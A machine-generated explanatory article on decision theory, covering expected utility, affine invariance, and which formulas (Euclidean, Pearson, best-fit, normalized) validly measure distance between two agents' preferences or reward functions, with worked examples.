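# How to measure the distance between two preferences: what utility functions and rankings allow

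## When two utility functions express the same preference

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. A preference ordering is the agent's ranking of those options, possibly with ties. The ranking has to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. It also has to be transitive, so an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must rank A at least as high as C. A distance between preferences is a number that measures how much two agents' rankings differ, and it is 0 when the rankings are identical. It can compare two voters, or a person and an AI system that acts for that person.

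Economists and philosophers usually describe a preference by a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. Many utility functions describe the same preference, so computing a distance from the numbers requires knowing which differences between two functions reflect different preferences and which reflect only the choice of scale. That depends on whether the preference covers just the options or also gambles between them.

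### Options, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose an agent likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and vanilla more than getting nothing. If only this ranking matters, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 (for nothing, vanilla and chocolate) describe it as well as 0, 3 and 8 do. Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be described by a utility function in this way (Bonanno 2015, *Game Theory*). Such a function is called ordinal, because only the order of its numbers has meaning.

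The order of the options is not enough to describe an agent's preference once the agent has to choose under uncertainty. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, such as a 50% chance of chocolate and a 50% chance of nothing. A sure thing is also a lottery, with probability 1 on one option. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the options' utilities, each weighted by the option's probability.

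The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple case in which two utility functions with the same order lead to different decisions. Someone is going for a walk, and the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry without an umbrella, next to stay dry while carrying one, and least to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain and leaving it at home is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Both functions rank the three outcomes the same way, so the different decisions must come from something other than order.

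### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utilities than the order of the outcomes. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version of it with Oskar Morgenstern in their 1944 book on game theory. Their theorem concerns an agent that ranks all lotteries over some set of options. It requires four conditions, which *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) lists under their usual names:

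- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds lottery A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No option is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when each is only one part of a larger lottery whose remaining part is the same in both cases.

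An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility function u such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

Bonanno's proof constructs the function explicitly for a finite set of options, starting from a best option and a worst one. By continuity, every option x has a probability p(x) such that the agent finds x exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best option with probability p(x) and the worst one otherwise. By independence, replacing each option in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery as good as it was. The resulting lottery contains only the best and worst options, and the chance of the best one is the average of the values p(x), weighted by the original probabilities. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best option, it ranks lotteries by this average, so p is a utility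 function.

The numbers therefore summarize choices. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists usually mean a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bonanno adds that it would make no sense to ask someone for her utility function, since she can have clear preferences without ever having heard of one.

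People do not always meet the four conditions. In a 1952 survey, which Bonanno recounts, the French economist Maurice Allais asked people well trained in probability to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Most preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $5 million is 1 and that of $1 million is w, the first answer requires 0.89 > 0.90w, so w is below 89/90. The second requires w > 0.89 + 0.10w, so w is above 89/90, and no value of w fits both answers. Bonanno concludes that expected utility is better read as a theory of how rational people should choose than as a description of how people do. A utility function fitted to answers like these is at best an approximation, and so is any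 distance computed from it.

### Why the scale is free

The second half of the theorem is that two utility functions express the same preference over lotteries exactly when a positive affine transformation turns one into the other. Such a transformation replaces u with au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

The easy direction is that u and au + b express the same preference when a is positive. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Multiplying every lottery's expected utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change which lottery ranks higher.

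For the other direction, let u and v both express the agent's preference over lotteries, and suppose the agent is not indifferent between all options. Fix a best option B and a worst option W. Take any option x and find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and the gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. Both functions have to give x the same expected utility as the gamble:

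u(x) = u(W) + p[u(B) − u(W)]

v(x) = v(W) + p[v(B) − v(W)]

The probability p is the same in both lines because it comes from the agent's preference, not from either function. Solving the first line for p and substituting it into the second gives v(x) = au(x) + b, with a = [v(B) − v(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)] and b = v(W) − au(W). Both differences in a are positive, so a is positive. Neither a nor b depends on x.

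Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a version of the uniqueness result that starts from any two options of which the agent prefers one, so it works even where no best or worst option exists. Denti also covers total indifference, where the agent finds all options equally good. Every utility function for this preference is constant, and adding a number turns any constant into any other. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) includes the uniqueness result in a computer-checked treatment of the theorem.

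The proof also shows how to find an agent's utility function by asking questions. With m options, Bonanno needs at most m − 1 questions. He first asks for the ranking. Then, for each option between the extremes, he asks what probability of the best option would make a gamble between the best and the worst equally good. In his example with five options, the agent ranks one at the top, ties two in the middle and ties two at the bottom. The best option gets a utility of 1 and the worst two get 0. The agent answers 0.4 for a middle option, so both middle options get a utility of 0.4, which completes the function.

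### The ice-cream puzzle

The online discussion *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* starts from an apparent counterexample. Vanilla has utility 3 and chocolate has utility 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is more than the 3 from certain vanilla. Adding 4 to both utilities should not change the preference. But vanilla now has utility 7 and a 50% chance of chocolate is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so certain vanilla seems better.

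The mistake is in the other half of the gamble. A 50% chance of chocolate is also a 50% chance of getting nothing, which had an unstated utility of 0 in the first calculation. That utility must rise to 4 when the others shift. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is more than 7, so the agent still chooses it. Zero has no special status on a utility scale, so an analyst who shifts the other outcomes but leaves this one at 0 describes an agent with different preferences.

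### What survives a change of scale

The order of the options stays the same because a is positive. Ratios of differences also stay the same, because b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio. On the original scale, the step from nothing to chocolate is (8 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 8/3 times the step from nothing to vanilla. On the shifted scale, it is (12 − 4) / (7 − 4), again 8/3. The inverse, 3/8, is the matching probability from the proof. This agent is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 37.5% chance of chocolate with nothing otherwise.

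The same ratio explains why the walker's choice about the umbrella differs between the two sets of utilities. The utility of carrying an umbrella in dry weather is halfway between the utilities of getting wet and walking dry without one in the first set, but only a third of the way up in the second. The walker should leave the umbrella at home when the chance of dry weather exceeds that fraction. At a chance of 0.4, the walker should therefore take it under the first set and leave it under the second.

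Two utility functions can express the same preference but assign different utilities to the same option, because the zero point is arbitrary. Ratios of utilities can differ too. If vanilla has utility 3 and chocolate 8, adding 4 to both changes the ratio of chocolate to vanilla from 8/3 to 12/7. Comparisons between sums can reverse. Twice vanilla's utility is less than chocolate's before the shift (6 against 8) and more after it (14 against 12), though nothing about the agent has changed. Expected utilities avoid this problem only because their weights always add up to 1.

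The difference between two utilities stays the same when both are shifted by the same amount, and a change of unit multiplies it. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proves that under mild conditions subtraction is the only way of combining two utilities that has both properties. Suppose f(J, M) is such a combination. Shifting both numbers down by M shows that f(J, M) = f(J − M, 0), so f depends only on the difference. Since a change of unit multiplies f by the same factor as the difference, f is proportional to the difference, with one constant for gains and possibly another for losses. A smoothness condition at zero makes the two constants equal.

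### Three levels of information

How many utility functions count as the same depends on what they are meant to record. The encyclopedia entry on rational choice compares utility with other scales of measurement. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, talc has 1 and topaz has 8, which means only that topaz scratches talc. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. A length in inches carries more information, and we can only multiply it by a constant without losing any, as when we convert it to centimeters. Utility over lotteries falls between these two scales. Three levels matter for comparing preferences, and the examples here start from the ice-cream agent's utilities of 0, 3 and 8.

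| What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of the options only | Any increasing function | 0, 9, 64 (the squares) |
| Preferences over lotteries | Positive affine transformations, separately for each agent | 4, 7, 12 |
| Utilities in a unit and from a zero that all agents share | None, or one common transformation for everybody | 4, 7, 12, if everyone else's numbers also go up by 4 |

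Squaring the utilities keeps the ranking but changes the attitude to risk. Vanilla would now match a 14% chance of chocolate instead of a 37.5% chance. Information at the first level is ordinal, and a utility function at the second level is usually called cardinal. The third level requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which neither rankings nor lotteries supply. Kenneth Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, thought that such comparison "has no meaning".

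### Equivalence classes, metrics and pseudometrics

The equivalence class of a utility function is the set of all utility functions that express the same preference. For preferences over lotteries, the class of u = (0, 3, 8) consists of every function au + b with a > 0, such as (4, 7, 12), (−8, −5, 0) and (0, 0.375, 1). It does not contain (0, −3, −8), which expresses the opposite preference. It also excludes (0, 5, 8), because someone with those utilities would take vanilla for certain over an even chance of chocolate or nothing. If only rankings matter, (0, 3, 8) and (0, 5, 8) are in the same class. The constant functions, which express total indifference, form their own class in both cases.

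Which utility functions count as equivalent depends on the purpose. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, asks which changes to a game's payoffs leave every player's best responses unchanged. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 5 is harmless. So is adding $10 to her payoff in every outcome where her opponent plays his third strategy. The bonus may change which strategy she hopes he will play, but she doesn't control that, so her own best choice stays the same. Rewards in tasks with many steps also allow harmless changes beyond positive affine transformations.

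Treating utility functions as lists of numbers and measuring the straight-line distance between them ignores all this. The distance between (0, 3, 8) and (4, 7, 12) is the square root of 48, about 6.9, even though they express the same preference. The distance between (0, 3, 8) and (0, 5, 8) is only 2, but agents with these two utility functions would choose differently.

A metric on a set of objects assigns each pair a distance d(x, y), a non-negative number that is zero exactly when x and y are identical. It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x), and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A pseudometric meets the same requirements, except that different objects may also be at distance 0.

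A distance between preferences defined on utility functions has to be a pseudometric, because different functions, such as (0, 3, 8) and (4, 7, 12), can express the same preference and should then be at distance 0. If a pseudometric d is zero within each class of functions that express the same preference, the distance between two preferences does not depend on which functions represent them. Let u and u′ express one preference, and v and v′ another. By the triangle inequality, d(u, v) ≤ d(u, u′) + d(u′, v′) + d(v′, v). The first and last terms are zero, so d(u, v) ≤ d(u′, v′). Exchanging the roles gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal. This makes d a distance between classes, and it is a metric on them if it is also zero only within a class.

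Among ice-cream agents who rank chocolate strictly first and getting nothing strictly last, the matching probability for vanilla determines the preference over lotteries. It is 0.375 for (0, 3, 8) and 0.625 for (0, 5, 8). The absolute difference between matching probabilities is a metric on this family of preferences, and it puts these two agents 0.25 apart. A distance that uses only the ranking of the three options puts them 0 apart, so it is only a pseudometric on preferences over lotteries, though it can be a metric on rankings.

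## How to test whether a proposed distance is valid

A formula d that turns two utility functions into a number is a valid distance between preferences only if it passes five tests. It must pass them for all utility functions u, v and w over the same finite list of options, except constant functions, which cause a separate problem.

1. Invariance: rescaling u and v separately leaves the distance unchanged. In symbols, d(au + b, cv + e) = d(u, v) for all positive a and c and any b and e.
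2. Zero: d(u, v) = 0 exactly when u and v express the same preference.
3. Symmetry: d(u, v) = d(v, u).
4. Triangle inequality: d(u, w) ≤ d(u, v) + d(v, w).
5. Opposites: no other preference is as far from u as its opposite, −u.

Invariance guarantees that two utility functions for the same preference have distance 0, because if v = au + b with a positive, then d(u, v) = d(u, u) = 0. The zero test also requires that two different preferences never have distance 0. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example of why this matters in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. (A reward function is the score that an AI agent learns to maximize.) A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both would pick A, so a distance that compared only their favorites would be 0. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, which the user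 likes least.

The triangle inequality saves work when one of the preferences is hard to determine. Gleave and colleagues suggest obtaining, just once, a stand-in that is known to be close to the true reward function. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true function, any other function's distance from the true one is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the stand-in.

The opposites test is based on the fact that −u reverses every strict preference that u expresses, and it isn't part of the definition of a metric. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this reversal with an agent who cares only about the probability of one option. This agent and its opposite agree about two lotteries only when both lotteries give that option the same probability, and then both agents are indifferent. A distance that is 0 for identical preferences and 1 for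 all others would pass every other test, even though it doesn't measure how much two agents disagree.

### Plain Euclidean distance

The Euclidean distance between two utility functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Suppose one agent assigns utilities (3, 2, 1) to three options, and a second assigns (30, 20, 10), which express the same preference in a smaller unit. The differences are 27, 18 and 9, so the distance is √1134, or about 33.7. A third agent, who has the opposite preference and assigns (1, 2, 3), is at a distance of √8, or about 2.8, from the first.

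Euclidean distance therefore puts the agent with the same preference about twelve times as far away as the agent with the opposite preference. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it fails the other three tests. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022) describes the same problem in machine learning, where reward functions with the same best behavior can be far apart in Euclidean distance.

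### Why both functions must be free to change separately

A weaker version of the invariance test applies the same a and b to both functions. Some useless formulas pass this version. One example is the Euclidean distance divided by the sum of the two functions' spreads, where the spread of a function is the square root of its summed squared deviations from its average. The spread of (3, 2, 1) is √2, or about 1.4, and that of (30, 20, 10) is about 14.1. A common shift cancels in the differences, and a common change of unit cancels in the division, so the ratio passes the weaker test.

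The ratio is 33.7 / 15.6, or about 2.2, for the two agents with the same preference and 2.8 / 2.8 = 1 for the two with opposite preferences. The order is still wrong because changing both functions together preserves the exchange rate between the agents' units, and their preferences over lotteries do not determine that rate. The weaker test would be enough only if the agents already shared a unit and a zero.

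One way to pass the full test is to standardize each function separately before comparing them. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions this way. Two functions that express the same preference have the same standardized version, so any distance between standardized versions is invariant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that these distances also pass the zero test, because they are 0 if and only if both reward functions rank all policies (rules for what the agent does in each situation) in the same order.

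### Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation r is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For two utility functions over m options, write U₁, …, Uₘ for the first agent's utilities minus their average, and V₁, …, Vₘ for the second agent's. With every option counting equally,

r = (U₁V₁ + … + UₘVₘ) / (spread of u × spread of v).

Subtracting the average removes any shift and dividing by the spreads removes any change of unit, so the correlation is the same for every pair of functions that express the same two preferences. It is 1 exactly when v = au + b for some positive a, and −1 exactly when this holds for some negative a. For the ice-cream agents with utilities (0, 3, 8) and (0, 5, 8), the correlation is 282/294, or about 0.96.

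Correlation measures similarity, so 1 − r is an obvious candidate for a distance. It runs from 0 for the same preference to 2 for opposite ones. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) reports that researchers use it to cluster data in gene expression analysis, brain imaging and cyber security, and shows that it breaks the triangle inequality. For example, the utility functions (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2) each have a correlation of 0.5 with (2, 3, 1), but their correlation with each other is −0.5. The distance between them is therefore 1.5, which is more than the sum of their distances to (2, 3, 1), 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

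Taking the square root fixes the failure. The three lengths become about 0.71, 0.71 and 1.22, so the detour is now longer than the direct route. Gleave and colleagues also divide by √2 to make the largest possible distance 1. The result, √((1 − r)/2), is the Pearson distance, and it passes all five tests.

### A best-fit repair that fails one test

Another natural idea is to keep Euclidean distance but first make harmless changes to v, choosing a ≥ 0 and any b so that av + b is as close to u as possible. The remaining distance still depends on u's unit, so we divide it by the spread of u.

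The best b makes the average of av + b equal to the average of u. What remains is to choose a so that aV is as close as possible to U. Writing s for the spread of u and t for the spread of v, the squared distance is

s² − 2a·r·s·t + a²t².

This is lowest at a = rs/t. If r is positive, that value is allowed and gives s²(1 − r²). Dividing by s² and taking the square root gives √(1 − r²). If r is zero or negative, the best allowed value is a = 0, which replaces v by a constant. The squared distance is then s², and the same two steps give 1.

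The best-fit distance depends only on r, so it is invariant and symmetric, and it is 0 only when r = 1. It also obeys the triangle inequality. The angle whose cosine is r is a metric, and the best-fit distance is the sine of this angle up to 90 degrees and 1 for larger angles. This function rises more and more slowly and then stays flat, so its value at the sum of two angles is never more than the sum of its values at each angle.

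The best-fit distance fails only the opposites test. The utility functions (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 3) have a correlation of 0. The two agents agree on how to rank the first two options and disagree on the last two, and the second agent is indifferent between the first and third. The best-fit distance between them is 1, the same as between (3, 2, 1) and its exact opposite. Someone using this distance to choose a representative could not tell a candidate who ignores her preferences from one who works against them.

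Allowing a to be negative is worse for preferences, because total disagreement then gets a distance of 0. The formula becomes √(1 − r²) for every r, and opposites fit each other perfectly with a = −1. *A Correlation-Based Distance* proposes this formula, which suits data in which a strong negative relationship counts as a close one. In *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, van Dongen and Enright (2012) distinguish formulas that put negatively correlated objects farthest apart from those that group them with positively correlated ones.

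The table compares (3, 2, 1) with five other utility functions.

| Other function | r | 1 − r | Best fit, a ≥ 0 | √(1 − r²) | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20, 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 3, 2) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| (1, 2, 3) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues study a more general best-fit distance for reward functions and prove that it never exceeds 1. As here, the bound holds because a function can always be shrunk towards zero. Their distance need not be symmetric. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones, they find two reward functions whose distance is 1/2 in one direction and 1 in the other. They also warn against rescaling both functions to minimize the distance, because shrinking both towards zero reduces the distance to zero whatever the preferences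 are.

### Why total indifference must be left out

A constant utility function has a spread of 0, so calculating its correlation with any other function requires dividing by zero. The difficulty comes from the preferences themselves, so a different formula wouldn't remove it.

Shrinking u = (3, 2, 1) towards its average gives (2.1, 2, 1.9), then (2.01, 2, 1.99), and so on. These functions all express the same preference as u, so each is at distance 0 from u. They approach (2, 2, 2), which expresses total indifference. If d is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the utilities change the distance as little as we like, the distance from u to (2, 2, 2) must also be 0.

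That breaks the zero test. The same argument puts any other function v at distance 0 from total indifference, so by the triangle inequality, d(u, v) is at most 0 + 0, and all preferences are at distance 0 from one another. In the topological version given by Durand and colleagues, the only open neighborhood of total indifference is the whole space of preferences, so they remove that point. The remaining preferences form a space shaped like a sphere, on which continuous distances exist.

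The alternative is to give up continuity. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC-type distance in which a reward function with no preferences is exactly 0.5 from every reward function that has some. This doesn't break the triangle inequality, since even opposites are only 1 apart, but it makes indifference an isolated point. If we used the same rule for utilities, (2.001, 2, 1.999) would be at distance 0 from (3, 2, 1) but 0.5 from (2, 2, 2). The opposites test also can't sensibly be applied to indifference, because indifference is its own opposite.

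Preferences that are nearly flat on a questionnaire's scale are hard to measure in practice, even when indifference is excluded. Suppose a survey yields utilities of (2.01, 2, 1.99), and each number could be off by 0.02. The true utilities could then be (1.99, 2, 2.01), which express the opposite preference. The distance to another agent could therefore be almost anything, and an analyst should report that uncertainty rather than a single number.

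### The objection that preferences support no distances

Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, uses Barzilai's theory of measurement to argue that differences between preference scores "do not constitute metric distances". Preference scores lack the absolute zero that geometric distances have. A score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 may only mean that an option is the worst one available. Only ratios of differences between scores have meaning, so Wolfert rejects methods that measure distances between scores as if they were positions.

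Wolfert criticizes a common method for choosing between options scored on several criteria, which is to pick the option closest to an imagined ideal. In one example, options A, B and C score (90, 10), (50, 50) and (10, 90) on two equally weighted criteria. Wolfert regards the three as tied because their weighted averages are equal, but B is closest to the ideal in Euclidean distance. In another example, replacing squared differences with absolute ones changes the winner from C to B.

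A distance between the scores of two options is not meaningful as an absolute amount, because rescaling the scores changes it. The gap between chocolate and vanilla is 5 on the scale (0, 3, 8) and 50 after multiplying every score by ten. Plain Euclidean distance between two agents' utility functions has the same defect, since it subtracts one agent's scores from the other's without a common unit.

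By contrast, a distance of zero between whole preferences means that two agents have the same preference, which doesn't require any option to have a utility of zero. Such a distance can also use only the ratios that Wolfert accepts. For example, the two ice-cream agents' matching probabilities differ by 0.25, and each probability is a ratio of differences on one agent's own scale.

Pearson correlation also starts by subtracting the average from each score and dividing by a measure of spread, as Wolfert does. Wolfert then permits only weighted sums of the standardized scores, while the correlation multiplies them. That restriction protects the meaning of each option's score, and the correlation doesn't assign scores to options.

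Durand and colleagues likewise use standardized utilities only to calculate how far apart two preferences are. They give two agents the standardized utilities (0.00, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). The second agent's lower number for the third option does not mean that this agent dislikes it more. We also cannot weigh the first agent's gain of 0.71 from replacing option 1 with option 2 against the second agent's loss of 0.35.

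Wolfert's complaint that the choice of metric is arbitrary also applies to distances between preferences. The Pearson distance and the angle whose cosine is r both pass all five tests, and so do other distances that give some options more weight than others. Durand and colleagues need additional conditions, including equal treatment of all options, to single out the angle.

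## Choosing the options, their weights and a common scale

A distance between preferences is invariant if the analyst standardizes each agent's utility function separately before comparing the functions. A normalization is a rule for doing this, and it picks one function to represent each preference. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the general form, in which the analyst subtracts one number from all of an agent's utilities and divides the results by another, with both numbers calculated from those utilities.

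The distance still depends on the rule used to scale the utilities. Durand and colleagues compare a rule that gives each agent's worst option −1 and best option 1 with a rule that makes the utilities sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. With three options, the first rule places all preferences except total indifference on six edges of a cube, while the second places them on a circle. Distances along the edges don't match distances around the circle.

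### Four normalizations

The table shows four rules applied to the ice-cream agent, whose utilities for nothing, vanilla and chocolate are 0, 3 and 8. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

| Rule | Formula for option x | Result for (0, 3, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1 | (u(x) − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | (0, 0.375, 1) |
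| Lowest 0, sum 1 | (u(x) − lowest) / (sum of all utilities after subtracting the lowest) | (0, 0.27, 0.73) |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation | (−1.11, −0.20, 1.31) |
| Reference options R and S | (u(x) − u(R)) / (u(S) − u(R)) | (0, 1, 2.67), if R is nothing and S is vanilla |

The range rule assumes that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size for every agent. An option's number is then the fraction of the agent's greatest possible gain that the option would provide. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists a similar interpretation among the reasons for normalizing.

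The range rule sets the scale using only the best and worst options, so it ignores how the others are spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes this its main objection. Suppose one agent gives 1 to five of ten options and 0 to the other five. A second agent gives 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the remaining eight. The range rule leaves both agents' numbers as they are. Equalizing the variances would make the second agent's best-to-worst gap 2.2 times as large as the first's.

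A single extreme option can also shrink the normalized differences between all the others. Suppose one agent's utilities for tea, coffee and water are 2, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 1 and 2. These preferences are opposite, and the Euclidean distance between them after range normalization is 1.41. If we add a poisoned drink with utility −198 for both agents, the normalized utilities become (1, 0.995, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 0.995, 1, 0), and the distance drops to 0.014, even though the agents still disagree about every choice between safe drinks. Correlation has the same problem, rising from −1 to 0.9999.

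Research on voting often uses utilities that sum to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), for example, assumes that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Several such functions can still represent the same preference. The utilities (0, 3, 8) and (4, 7, 12) represent the same preference, but dividing each by its sum gives (0, 0.27, 0.73) and (0.17, 0.30, 0.52), which are 0.27 apart. The assumption suits utilities with a meaningful zero. Otherwise the analyst has to set the lowest utility to 0 first, as in the version Amartya Sen described in 1970.

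Sen's version assumes that the options' advantages over the worst one add up to the same total for everyone, so reversing two preferences can change the distance between them. Suppose there are four options, and one agent cares only about getting the first while another cares only about getting the second. Their normalized utilities are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which are 1.41 apart. If we reverse both preferences, one agent cares only about avoiding the first option and the other only about avoiding the second. Their utilities become (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓), which are only 0.47 apart.

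Adding an option also changes the unit. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, study the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which scores options on several weighted criteria and usually makes the scores on each criterion sum to 1. In their example, the first option beats the second by 0.523 to 0.477. Adding a third option puts the second ahead of the first by 0.346 to 0.321, though neither of the two has changed. Scoring the third option against the original two as fixed benchmarks keeps their scores at 0.523 and 0.477 and gives the third 0.684.

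Rescaling each person's utilities to mean 0 and variance 1 uses every option to set the scale. This rule assumes that everyone's utilities vary equally around their average. With m options, the Euclidean distance between two representatives is 2√m times the Pearson distance, so pairs with a higher correlation are always closer.

An analyst can set a common scale by giving reference option R the value 0 and reference option S the value 1, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Adding options doesn't change the existing numbers, but the rule assumes that everyone prefers S to R, and by the same amount. Suppose S is vanilla. An agent who dislikes it might have utilities (0, −2, 8) for R, vanilla and chocolate. Dividing by −2 gives (0, 1, −4), which turns chocolate from the best option into the worst. An agent who barely cares about vanilla, with utilities (0,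 0.1, 8), gets (0, 1, 80), and the 80 dominates a Euclidean distance. The analyst should choose references that all the agents clearly rank the same way.

All four rules also magnify the errors in nearly flat survey answers. If someone answers 50, 52 and 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, the range rule divides by 3, so an error of 2 points covers two thirds of the normalized scale. For someone who used the full scale, the same error would cover 2%.

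### Matching the normalization to the distance

A sensible normalization combined with a sensible distance can still fail the opposites test. After range normalization, the Euclidean distance from (1, 0.5, 0) to its opposite, (0, 0.5, 1), is 1.41, but the distance to (0, 1, 1), which isn't its opposite, is 1.5.

Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by using the same measure of length in both steps. They shift each agent's utilities, divide the shifted vector by its length, and define the distance as half the length of the difference between the two resulting vectors. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so the distance is at most 1. They also require a measure for which the length of a sum equals the sum of the lengths only when both vectors point the same way. Two agents can then be at distance 1 only if their vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Euclidean length meets this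 condition, but the sum of absolute values does not. With the mean as the shift, Euclidean length produces the Pearson distance.

### How the normalization can change the answer

Suppose an agent has utilities u = (1, 0, 0, 0) over four options, and we want to know whether A = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) or B = (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0) is closer to u. All three already run from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | u and A | u and B | Nearer to u |
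|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1, Euclidean distance | 0.50 | 0.57 | A |
| Lowest 0 and sum 1, Euclidean distance | 0.47 | 0.54 | A |
| Correlation (higher is nearer) | 0.870 | 0.889 | B |
| Option 2 set to 0 and option 1 to 1, Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 0.67 | B |

On the range scale, A is nearer to u because it differs by 0.5 on one option, while B differs by 0.4 on each of two, for a total of 0.8. Correlation depends on how much of an agent's variation comes from differences among the three options that u treats as equal. That share is 24% for A and 21% for B, so B is nearer by this measure.

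The choice of reference options matters too. With options 4 and 1 as references instead of 2 and 1, the numbers would be the same as on the range scale, and A would be nearer. All these calculations use the same preferences correctly, but they disagree because each makes a different assumption about which gaps are equally large for different agents.

### Why the list of options matters

Two agents with utilities (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) have a correlation of 0.50. If we list the third option three times instead of once, the utilities become (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the correlation rises to 0.69. Nobody's preferences have changed. The correlation rises because the agents agree that the third option is worst, and we now count that agreement three times. Listing the first option three times instead lowers the correlation to 0.40.

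*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining moral theories, compares five normalizations and finds that only the range rule is unaffected by adding copies of an option, since a copy can't change the highest or lowest value. Copies can still change the distance between two normalized utility functions. After range normalization, the Euclidean distance between (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) is 0.71, and adding two copies of the first option raises it to 1.

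Irrelevant details can also introduce copies, which is a serious problem for variance-based rules according to the same post. Suppose two agents compare plans for tomorrow, when sun and rain are equally likely. A plan specifies one of two actions for each kind of weather. The agents agree about what to do in the sun and disagree equally strongly about what to do in the rain, so their correlation over the four plans is 0. Now suppose that, if it rains, a letter will arrive in blue or black ink with equal chances. Neither agent cares about the color, but a plan can now specify different actions for blue and black, which makes eight plans. The correlation over these is ⅓, because half of the eight plans choose a different rain action for each color, and the agents' disagreement about rain averages out in those plans. The effect disappears if we list the final outcomes, weighted by their probabilities,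 instead of the plans.

Short lists cause a different problem. With two options, every agent who isn't indifferent has range-normalized utilities (1, 0) or (0, 1), so any two such agents either agree completely or are completely opposed. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends against normalizing anew for each decision, partly because this makes every decision equally important to everyone. It favors normalizing over all the option sets that someone might face, which is harder because the analyst must know roughly where an option stands among many that aren't part of the current decision.

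### Weighting the options

Weights make the importance of each option explicit. Let w₁, …, wₘ be positive and sum to 1. The weighted correlation first subtracts each agent's weighted average from its utilities, giving U₁, …, Uₘ and V₁, …, Vₘ, and then computes

r = (w₁U₁V₁ + … + wₘUₘVₘ) / √[(w₁U₁² + … + wₘUₘ²)(w₁V₁² + … + wₘVₘ²)].

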